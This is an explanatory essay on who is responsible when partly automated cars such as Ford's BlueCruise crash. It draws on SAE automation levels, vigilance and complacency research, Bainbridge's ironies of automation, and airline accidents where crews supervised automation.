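# Responsibility gaps and moral outsourcing in partly automated driving

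## What does a partly automated car ask of its driver?

Partial automation is a form of driver assistance in which a car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In 2025, more than two million Ford cars and trucks had Ford's version, BlueCruise, or some of its elements, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. By the autumn of 2026, by Ford's count, customers had driven a billion miles with their hands off the wheel, as Dnistran reported in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

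Partly automated driving splits one job between a person and a machine, which makes it harder than it used to be to say who is responsible when the car hits something. Drivers can blame the machine ("the car did it"), and the companies that build and sell the car can blame the driver, who was supposed to be watching. Judging either claim requires knowing exactly what the driver's job is.

### The six levels

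SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), based on who does which part of the driving. The parts are controlling steering and speed, watching the road and responding to events on it, and the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

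| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Person in the car, on request |
| 4, high driving automation | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
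| 5, full driving automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car, so the same car can run at Level 1 on one stretch of a trip and Level 2 on the next. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only briefly.

At Level 2, the system continuously steers and controls speed together, within limited conditions. The driver decides when to switch the feature on and off, supervises it, and immediately takes over the whole task when necessary. In SAE International's wording, the driver also "completes" the watching and responding, because a Level 2 feature does some of this itself, such as slowing down for a slower car ahead, but cannot recognize or respond to some events. The supervising driver has to catch whatever the system misses, usually without a list of what it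 will miss. According to SAE International's chart in *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE Update, 2022), you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

The driver's job changes greatly between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 3 driver may look away from the road until the system issues a request to take over. SAE International compares this driver to someone who hears a fire alarm without having been watching it. Level 3 requires only this kind of receptiveness, though the driver still may not sleep or ignore a blown tire because no alert came. The system must issue its request early enough for a person to respond, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. A Level 2 driver cannot wait for an alert, because even in cars that give some warnings, the absence of one is no evidence that the road ahead is clear.

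The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no test can establish that level. The manufacturer also determines the driver's role, through the design and the instructions. How people behave changes neither. SAE International notes that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. A Level 2 feature that goes a month without needing a correction therefore remains Level 2 for as long as its manufacturer says so, and the driver has the same duty to supervise it on the last day of that month as on the first.

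### How BlueCruise divides the work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, described BlueCruise in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The description covers the first version, in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV. BlueCruise combines two older features: adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has set and keeps a distance from the car in front, and lane centering, which steers. To start both together, the driver must have the car in the middle of a lane with visible markings on both sides, look at the road ahead, and apply some force to the steering wheel.

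After that there are two modes. Hands-required mode works on any type of road with suitable lanes, at up to 113 mph. A sensor detects force on the steering wheel, and a camera follows the driver's eyes and head. If the sensor detects no force for 15 seconds, a warning appears. Hands-free mode works only up to 80 mph and only on what Ford calls Blue Zones, certain highways with entrance and exit ramps for which the car has detailed maps. In this mode, only the camera monitors the driver. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car automatically switches to hands-required mode and signals the change with a different icon on the instrument panel.

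Both modes are Level 2. The hands-free mode requires a subscription and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must still watch the road just as closely.

The driver monitoring system, which consists of the camera and its software, checks whether the driver is attentive. In the version the NTSB examined, it counts a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. A look at the road as short as a fifth of a second resets the five-second clock. The car first gives panel warnings and chimes, then a continuous sound and a vibration. If the driver still does not look up, it brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. Ford's help page for owners, *Why am I getting a Watch the Road warning with BlueCruise*, lists looking down at one's lap among the top three causes of these warnings.

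Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the car's sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can confuse a road sign or a bridge support with a stopped car at long range, and braking hard for a bridge would endanger the vehicles behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and might still act, but Ford told the NTSB that at highway speed and at night it would not expect the current generation of such systems to detect a stopped car reliably enough to brake for it. The driver therefore has to watch for stopped cars in practice, as well as officially.

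Ford tells owners in the manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times," and adds that the system does not relieve them of the duty to drive with care. The driver will still have to watch the road with the second generation of BlueCruise, which is due in 2027 in an electric pickup called the Fathom and will take the truck from highway on-ramp to off-ramp, according to Levin in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. The hands-free hardware will be standard on every Fathom, including the base model, which will start at $28,350 according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The price is really the point*.

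### Four meanings of "responsible"

Ford tells drivers that they are responsible, but "responsible" has at least four meanings, and arguments about crashes go wrong when people slide from one to another. Suppose a bus driver brakes hard for a dog, and a standing passenger falls and breaks a wrist. The driver is causally responsible because his braking produced the fall, though the dog was also a cause. He has role responsibility, meaning the duties of his position, which include getting passengers to their stops unhurt. Legal responsibility concerns whom the law can punish or make pay, and in some places the bus company will owe the passenger compensation even though nobody there did anything wrong. Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters for blame, concerns whether the driver deserves reproach, which he doesn't if he had no better option.

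In a crash under partial automation, the same four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. The car's steering may have caused the collision while the person in the seat still had the role of driver. SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so classifying a car as Level 2 does not settle who is liable. In Germany, the trade magazine Autohaus points out in *Ford Blue Cruise* that Ford lets its customers take their hands off the wheel on the autobahn but does not release them from liability. Whether such a driver also deserves blame is a separate question. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, observe that moral and legal responsibility often overlap but never fully coincide.

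Moral blame usually requires both control and knowledge. Control means that the person could have prevented the harm. A driver lacks control if well-maintained brakes fail without warning on a hill and the car rolls into the one below. Knowledge means that the person knew, or should have known, what was happening and what might result. A driver lacks it if they check behind the car and then back over a bicycle that a child has just slid under the bumper. However, a driver who skipped brake service for three years is to blame for losing control, and one who never looked behind the car is to blame for not knowing the bicycle was there.

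Both conditions are harder to assess for a supervising driver. Ford tells owners that pressing the brake pedal switches BlueCruise off, but the pedal gives drivers control only if they see the hazard with enough road left to stop. Drivers may also lack knowledge of the 65 mph rule. Ford warns in the manual that adaptive cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but does not state there that the car will not slow for stopped vehicles above that speed, so a conscientious owner could read the whole manual without learning this.

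In Ford's defense, an owner who has been told to watch for everything does not seem to need a list of exceptions, but people probably decide how closely to watch partly by what they think the car can handle. Ford had some warning of this while it was developing BlueCruise. Confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019, which The Wall Street Journal reviewed, show that some drivers misunderstood features, stopped paying attention to the road, or failed to respond to warnings. Ford told the newspaper that it improved the dashboard graphics and messages before the launch and has found no sign of confusion among customers since.

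### When watching slips

Four terms for a driver's state of mind or conduct are easy to confuse. Vigilance is the capacity to keep watching for a rare event over a long time. Trust is an attitude, the driver's expectation that the system will do its part. Automation complacency is the behavior of watching the system less than the situation requires, usually after it has worked well for a while. Overreliance means depending on the system for more than it can do. The NTSB used this term to describe the drivers in two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024.

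Complete trust in the car and loss of vigilance often occur together, but either can occur alone. A tired driver who distrusts the car can still become unable to stay alert, and one who trusts it completely may keep watching out of habit. The difference matters because it is easier to blame people for how they choose to behave than for losing the ability to pay attention.

### Gaps and outsourcing

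A responsibility gap occurs when someone seems to be to blame for a harm, or obliged to answer for it, but nobody meets the conditions for either. Santoni de Sio and colleagues credit the idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that it is fair to blame people only if they have some ability to predict and control events, and that machines that learn can make prediction and control very difficult. Moral outsourcing means placing responsibility for a human choice on a machine or another outside agent.

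An invented case shows the difference. Ana is driving home on the highway with partial automation on, her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road. Low sun falls on a strip of fresh tar, the software misclassifies the strip as a lane marking, and in less than half a second the car swerves into a motorcyclist beside it and kills him. Ana has no time to counter the swerve. The engineers tested the camera for years, as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask, and never came across this combination of light and tar. The motorcyclist's family want to know who did this to him. But Ana lacked control, the engineers lacked knowledge, and a car is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame. If that is the whole story, there is a death and no culprit. (Philosophers dispute whether real cases are ever quite like this.)

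In a variant of this case, the only difference is that a manager at the carmaker had read test reports of exactly this swerve and released the software anyway to meet a launch date. After the crash, he tells reporters that the AI made a mistake. There is no responsibility gap this time, because the manager knew about the problem and could have prevented the death. He is blaming software for his own decision. If he had instead told reporters that Ana should have been supervising the car, he would still have been shifting his responsibility, but onto a person who could have done nothing to prevent the crash.

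## Why does attention fade when a machine does most of the work?

Ana was watching the road when her car swerved, but watching made no difference. A driver who was looking down at their lap seems much easier to judge, though people have more control over some causes of inattention than others. Psychologists have studied these causes since the Second World War.

### Watching for something rare

Allied radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips of German U-boats. *Workload Transition*, a book about sudden changes in workload, recounts that the observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

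In Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like face in even steps and had to report its occasional double steps. They reported fewer of them as time went on, and this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was clear after the first half hour. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decrement by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break, or telling them how they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

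The decline is substantial, but in experiments at three laboratories people still caught more than half of the signals. With about 30 signals an hour, one group went from catching nearly 85% to about 75%, and the other two went from around 70% to a little over 50%. People also become slower to respond, as McCormack found in 1958 over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. If a driver takes an extra half second to respond, a car at 70 mph travels about 50 feet farther.

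Psychologists still disagree about what exactly gets worse. Suppose a driver at dusk sees a dark patch in the lane far ahead, which could be a shadow or a stopped car. After an hour, the driver might be worse at telling shadows from cars, which researchers call a loss of sensitivity. Or the driver might be just as good at it but need to be surer before reacting, which is a stricter criterion. Signal detection theory separates these by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Someone with a stricter criterion reports fewer real signals but also fewer imaginary ones, while someone who has lost sensitivity gets no such compensation. (Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression a signal makes and the average impression a non-signal makes, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions.)

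In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a version of the clock, found a loss of sensitivity. Some early researchers thought the pace of events might explain the difference, with sensitivity falling more when events come quickly. More recently, others have questioned how much of the decline comes from sensitivity. A driver's criterion can become stricter without a deliberate choice, because people can become slower to call something a hazard without noticing.

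Rare signals are especially hard to catch. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The less often this happened, the smaller the share that people caught. Even in the condition with the fewest targets, one appeared every 100 seconds on average. A supervising driver may go months without having to correct the car, and nobody has run a clock test with gaps that long. A highway is also much more interesting to look at than a clock, which might help drivers stay alert, so the laboratory percentages don't carry over to the road.

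### Too little to do

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that people's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the work they have. If they are right, a driver whose car is steering and controlling the speed has no reserve of attention for emergencies. When the car suddenly needs help, the demands on the driver jump, and the driver has less capacity to meet them than someone who had been driving all along. This theory is only one possible explanation for why people perform badly when they have too little to do.

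A simpler explanation is that people start thinking about something else. Jerison and Pickett pointed out in 1963 that participants in vigilance experiments might sometimes not be attending to the display at all, because they had looked away, dozed off, or started daydreaming with their eyes still on it. During these lapses they report no signals, real or imagined, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. Daydreaming is also hard to detect in a car. A driver who is planning dinner while looking straight down the highway would probably pass BlueCruise's camera check.

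Drivers whose minds wander also lose track of what is going on around them. *Situation awareness* is a person's moment-by-moment grasp of the state of a system and its surroundings. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* describes maintaining it as active mental work that requires directing attention and drawing inferences, and counts this work as part of the crew's workload. Looking in the right direction is therefore not enough. A driver who has been steering for the last ten minutes probably knows that there is a truck in the next lane and that the driver behind is too close, but a driver whose car has been steering itself may have to find this out, possibly within two seconds.

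### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) combines several of these problems into a general argument about automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

Her argument starts with designers who consider human operators unreliable and so automate as much as they can. They can't automate everything, so the operators get the remaining tasks, whether or not people are good at them. The two most important are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

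Taking over requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. Automation removes the easy work that would keep operators in practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge wrote that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge also fades without use. Operators need a current picture of the process too, and this takes time to build. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, but an operator who must suddenly take over from the automation gets no such time. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

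Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge said that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore need to add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver could presumably keep a hand on the wheel to satisfy a sensor without noticing much about the road. Companies also install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if a computer weighs more factors than a person can and does so faster, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

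Her last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most expensive off-the-job training, because they hardly ever have to intervene and so get the least practice at work. She also reported a worry that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Some of this applies less well to cars than to plants. Drivers with BlueCruise still steer by hand on every street that isn't suitable for it, so their skills should fade slowly. "Impossible" is also too strong a word for the vigilance research, in which people still caught at least half the signals after an hour or two. But cars are a harder case in one respect, because drivers have less time to respond. Bainbridge thought people could manage a failure if they had several minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that unfold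 within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said they should not build the process.

Applied strictly, that rule would count against partial automation at highway speed. A carmaker could rightly reply that ordinary driving also depends on people reacting within seconds, and that society accepts the resulting deaths. But a person who is already steering doesn't first have to notice that they are needed.

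Bainbridge also objected to the designers' low opinion of operators. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this objection to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. It argues that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although training, procedures and automation would rarely work without people who adapt. For example, a driver whose attention fades after forty minutes can also recognize a mattress in the road when the car does not.

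### Learning to trust the machine

A person can also stop watching because watching has never turned out to be necessary. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) suggests that trust shapes how people rely on machines, much as it shapes how they rely on each other. A driver's trust comes from many sources, including advertising and what friends say, but experience with the car probably influences it most.

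Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how a machine's track record affects the people watching it. They had 40 people perform a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Each person did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The person also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

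The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what the routine missed than the people with variable reliability. The constant condition included low reliability as well as high, so the routine's consistency seems to have mattered, not just how well it worked.

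In a second experiment, people only had to watch the systems. They caught the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability was constant or variable. This suggests that people in the first experiment were able to see the failures but were attending to the tracking and the fuel. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Mackworth's, because the decline he found became clear at about 30 minutes, and these sessions may have been too short to show it.

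Supervising drivers officially have a single task, like the people in the second experiment, but they can easily find others, such as using a phone or arguing with a passenger. The experiment was very different from highway driving, because failures came often and missing one hurt nobody. Still, it shows that how well a person monitors a system can deteriorate within 20 minutes, well before fatigue would be the obvious explanation.

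In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined complacency and automation bias in one model. They argue that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as not braking for a stopped car because no warning sounded, and errors of commission, such as moving into an occupied lane because the system suggested it.

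In the model, three things determine how much attention a person gives to the automated task: the person's own tendencies, the situation (above all, how much else there is to do), and the automation, including how reliable and consistent it is. If the person pays less attention, usually nothing bad happens, because the automation works. The person takes this as a sign that it was safe to pay less attention, and pays still less each time until the automation fails.

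Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. If that holds for drivers, telling them in the owner's manual to stay attentive will do little, just as urging did little for the people watching Mackworth's clock.

### Two hundred quiet hours

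How much should a driver learn from a car that has never gone wrong? Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one system fails and needs the driver to take over once in 300 hours on average, and another once in 100,000 hours. Suppose also that failures come at random and at a steady rate. The chance of driving for *t* hours without a failure is then e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average number of hours between failures.

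| | Fails once in 300 hours | Fails once in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a driver has 200 hours without a failure | about 51% | about 99.8% |
| Failures per day among a million drivers, at an hour each | about 3,300 | 10 |

A driver who uses the car for an hour a day reaches 200 hours in under seven months. By then, about half of all drivers with the worse system will have needed to rescue the car. The other half will have had the same trouble-free experience as nearly everyone with the better system. Going 200 hours without a rescue is only about twice as likely with the better system as with the worse one (99.8% against 51%), so drivers who started out thinking the two were equally likely should now be about 66% confident that they have the better one. It would take about 900 hours without a rescue, or two and a half years, for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favor of the better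 system.

After 200 hours without a problem, most people would feel more than 66% confident. Yet across a million drivers, the worse system produces about 3,300 failures a day. If drivers caught 99% of them, they would still miss about 33 a day.

Real failures cluster in particular places and conditions, which makes a driver's record even less informative. A driver who has gone two hundred hours without a failure on the same commute has learned very little about how the system will handle a different road in low sun. Drivers who relax after several good months are drawing a natural conclusion, but their evidence doesn't support it. The carmaker, which can collect data from the whole fleet, could distinguish the two systems within a day.

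### Does complacency explain anything?

To call someone complacent is to say that they watched too little, without saying how much would have been enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, made this point in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the word in safety investigations, quotes them: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator." People cannot watch several things at once, so even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some signals. A missed signal therefore does not show complacency. To show complacency, researchers first need a standard of optimal monitoring, meaning how often an ideal observer would check the system given how often it fails, how serious a miss would be, and what else needs attention. Then they have to show that the person checked less often than that.

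It is hard to say how closely a supervising driver should watch the car. An ideal observer would check a car that fails every 300 hours much more often than one that fails every 100,000 hours, and most drivers cannot tell which they have. Ford tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, a standard by which even a glance at the radio counts as complacency.

The objection also applies to the 1993 experiment, in which Parasuraman and colleagues compared groups of people with each other and not with an ideal observer. Perhaps the people with constant automation were sensibly concentrating on the tracking and fuel tasks, which they had to do themselves. This defense is harder to make for the people whose automation was consistently poor, since an ideal observer would presumably have monitored it closely.

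Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized the concept of complacency itself, using it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They argued that the word replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. For example, an investigator might say that a driver didn't brake because she was complacent, when the only evidence of her complacency is that she didn't brake. They also argued that no evidence could count against such a model, because missing a problem is taken as proof of complacency, while catching one is taken to mean only that the person wasn't complacent that time. Their third objection was that people apply these ideas to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on uncertain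 states of mind and more on what people do.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, citing a large body of experiments to defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physical signs and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance, so claims about them can be shown to be false. For these three concepts, this is a good answer to the charge of circularity. If a questionnaire shows that a driver trusts the car completely, and she later fails to brake, the evidence for her trust doesn't depend on the failure. But complacency, the main example in the attack, is not one of the three concepts they defended.

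*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* acknowledges that researchers knew well when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, for example by occasionally returning control to the operator, but had no strong psychological theory of it. The paper offers a computational model to fill that gap.

Dekker and Hollnagel seem to be wrong about the experiments but right about many uses of "complacency" after an accident. The 1993 prediction, that people with constant automation would catch fewer failures than the others, could have proved false. "Complacency" is testable as a name for that pattern, but it is a much weaker explanation of a single crash when all anyone knows is that the driver did not react. The same is true of "overreliance," the NTSB's term, which Parasuraman and Riley also use in their definition of the misuse of automation. A recording of the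 driver's eyes would provide independent evidence of how closely the driver was watching the road, but investigators would still need something like Moray and Inagaki's standard to judge whether that was close enough.

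## What does aviation show about people who supervise automation?

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades longer than drivers have. Airlines select and train them for this work, researchers can test them in realistic simulators, and flight recorders show what the plane did and what the crew said before a crash. Investigators can therefore often explain how a crew missed something, rather than just attributing it to complacency.

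### A fire that wasn't there

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airliners with "glass cockpits," in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alerting system falsely warned of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

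An airliner can fly without one of its engines, and a real fire could spread, so a pilot might reasonably shut down the engine on a doubtful warning. But the pilots gave a different reason. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that they remembered seeing several other signs of fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none of these signs had been there. A driver who insists after a crash that the road looked clear could likewise be sincere but mistaken.

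In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid to find out how much the automation itself contributes to such errors. Eighty students tracked a target on a computer while watching gauges and a map. For half of them, the aid announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and the map always were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these six on average, and students without it missed 3%. In another six cases, the aid gave advice that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time.

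Both groups had the same gauges, so a general tendency to slack off can't explain the difference. However, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events against 84 for the others, because the aid helped them in the many cases where it worked. Partial automation could likewise prevent some crashes and cause others that an unassisted driver would have avoided. Even if it prevented more than it caused, someone would still have to be held responsible for the crashes it caused.

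### Where pilots' minds go

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had eighteen Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulated arrival into New York and decide for themselves how much of the descent to hand over to the computer. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly (planning ahead, for example), or something unrelated.

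Automation is supposed to free pilots to think about the bigger picture, and to some extent it did. With more automation, 56% of the pilots' thoughts were about the flight more broadly, compared with 29% with less. More automation didn't make their minds wander more often. They reported unrelated thoughts 18% of the time with more automation and 21% with less. Mind-wandering depended instead on whether they had something to do. They reported unrelated thoughts 25% of the time when their hands were off the automation's controls and 2% when they were adjusting them. Their minds also wandered more when they were meeting their assigned altitudes and speeds (21%) than when they were missing them (7%).

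Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots are disciplined about when they daydream. That is somewhat reassuring, but pilots can only choose their moments by how the flight seems to be going, and a supervisor matters most when everything seems fine but isn't. The numbers are also rough, because the pilots gave 144 answers in all, only 24 of them with less automation, and they knew that someone was evaluating them. Casner and Schooler expected minds to wander more on long, quiet flights.

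The same researchers later studied monitoring, and UC Santa Barbara described the results. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to 50% of the time when nobody interrupted them. Interruptions, such as calls from air traffic control, kept fatigue down but made pilots miss things. Overall, they missed a quarter of the events they were supposed to catch.

### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a 747 simulator to test what 16 airline pilots could still do without the automation. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours. Only two said that, to stay in practice, they at least sometimes turned off both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make.

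The pilots still flew well by hand. On the approach to the airport with both aids off, they never strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, and they missed only three of 48 speed assignments by more than 10 knots. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Nearly all could work the old radio navigation equipment, but they made their serious errors when they didn't check the chart, work out where they were, and decide what had to happen next.

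The researchers also secretly disabled some warnings and fed the pilots false instrument readings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, yet 12 followed it away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 slowed or climbed until the stall warning went off. In a stall, the wings lose much of their lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

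Bainbridge worried that physical skills would deteriorate without use, but these pilots' hands-on flying held up better than their ability to work out what was happening. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that skills fade when pilots stop following what the automation is doing. But the correlations may instead arise because some people are less focused than others, both on routine flights and in emergencies. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment identifies the weak skills without proving that automation weakened them. Some older evidence does suggest that disuse matters. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, trained pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their control skills, but their memory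 for procedures declined significantly.

### Three crashes

On December 29, 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The wheel was down, but the light had burned out. The crew of Flight 401 had the autopilot hold the plane at 2,000 feet while they dealt with the light. Someone probably pushed against the control column, which switched off the altitude hold, and the plane began to sink so gently that nobody noticed. A chime sounded for half a second, and no one reacted. An air traffic controller saw a low altitude on his screen and asked how things were coming along, but didn't mention the altitude. The plane hit the Everglades, and 101 people died.

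The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes, because the landing gear light had distracted them. The autopilot contributed, since pushing on the control column could change its mode with almost no indication to the crew. But three pilots and an off-duty maintenance specialist were in the cockpit, and none of them was assigned to watch the altitude while the others looked at the light.

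On Air France 447, the pilots suddenly had to take over from the automation. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Because the speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the flight controls lost their protection against stalling. The captain was on a rest break. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, slowed down and stalled within about a minute. Valid speed readings soon returned, but the crew never recognized the stall, which they could have ended by lowering the nose in time. The plane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

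France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the sequence began with the blocked tubes and the disconnection, followed by the copilot's control movements and the crew's failure to diagnose the stall. It also faulted the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and a cockpit that did not clearly show that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning made things worse because it went silent when the measured speed became very low, so lowering the nose, the right response, could set it off again.

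The false-airspeed test by Casner and colleagues, published five years after the crash, suggests that most experienced pilots could get close to a stall when their speed readings fail. But 14 of the 16 pilots tested lowered the nose at the first warning, which the Air France copilot did not do. On this evidence, it is easier to excuse the crew for nearing a stall than for failing to recover.

The crew of Asiana 214 misunderstood what the automation was doing. On July 6, 2013, their Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. An instructor was supervising the pilot flying, who was experienced but new to the 777. The pilot flying selected a mode that made the plane start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This stopped the autothrottle from maintaining the airspeed, as it normally does, but he thought it still would. The Flight Safety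 Foundation recounts that by the time the crew realized they had to abandon the landing, the plane could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The NTSB gave the probable cause as four failures by the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and waited too long to abandon the landing. AIN reported in *Asiana 214* that the contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Fatigue and the instructor's poor supervision also contributed. In 2014 the NTSB issued 27 recommendations, including 15 to the US regulator and two to Boeing, so it did not treat the crew as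 the only problem.

Australian Aviation quoted defenders of the automation, who pointed out that it had made more than 55 million safe landings. This is good evidence that the system seldom leads to a crash, but it doesn't show that pilots understand it, because they can land safely for years without meeting the exception. Modern airliners also have many modes that pilots can misunderstand. Boeing researchers counted about 25 in a typical airliner in 2004, according to AeroSafety World (2008). Mosier describes an earlier crash near Strasbourg, in which the pilots of an Airbus A320 apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They had the autopilot in a different mode, in which the same setting, "–33," meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the plane flew into a mountain.

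### What airlines changed

According to Shively, Lachter and colleagues, airlines introduced crew resource management after investigators found the crew at fault in a number of accidents, and medicine and other industries have since adopted it. The method trains people in the cockpit to work as a team and use what each of them knows. Airlines also changed the second pilot's title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring," with a clearer duty to follow the flight path and speak up about deviations. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often and issued a rule requiring training in monitoring, recovering from stalls, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

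Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1972, but it is hard to say how much these measures contributed. Engines, weather forecasts and simulators also improved over that period, and planes gained terrain warning systems, which would probably have alerted the Eastern crew.

Experiments give more direct but mixed evidence. In a second study, Skitka tried several ways of reducing automation bias. Students who learned only that they could check the aid's advice followed 3.8 of its six wrong recommendations on average, while those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.6. This is a substantial improvement and a partial exception to the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent the bias. But ordering students to verify the advice, or adding the word "verify" to each message, made no significant difference.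 Nothing Skitka tried reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid didn't alert them. This error is more worrying for a supervising driver, because a car that doesn't recognize a hazard usually won't warn of it.

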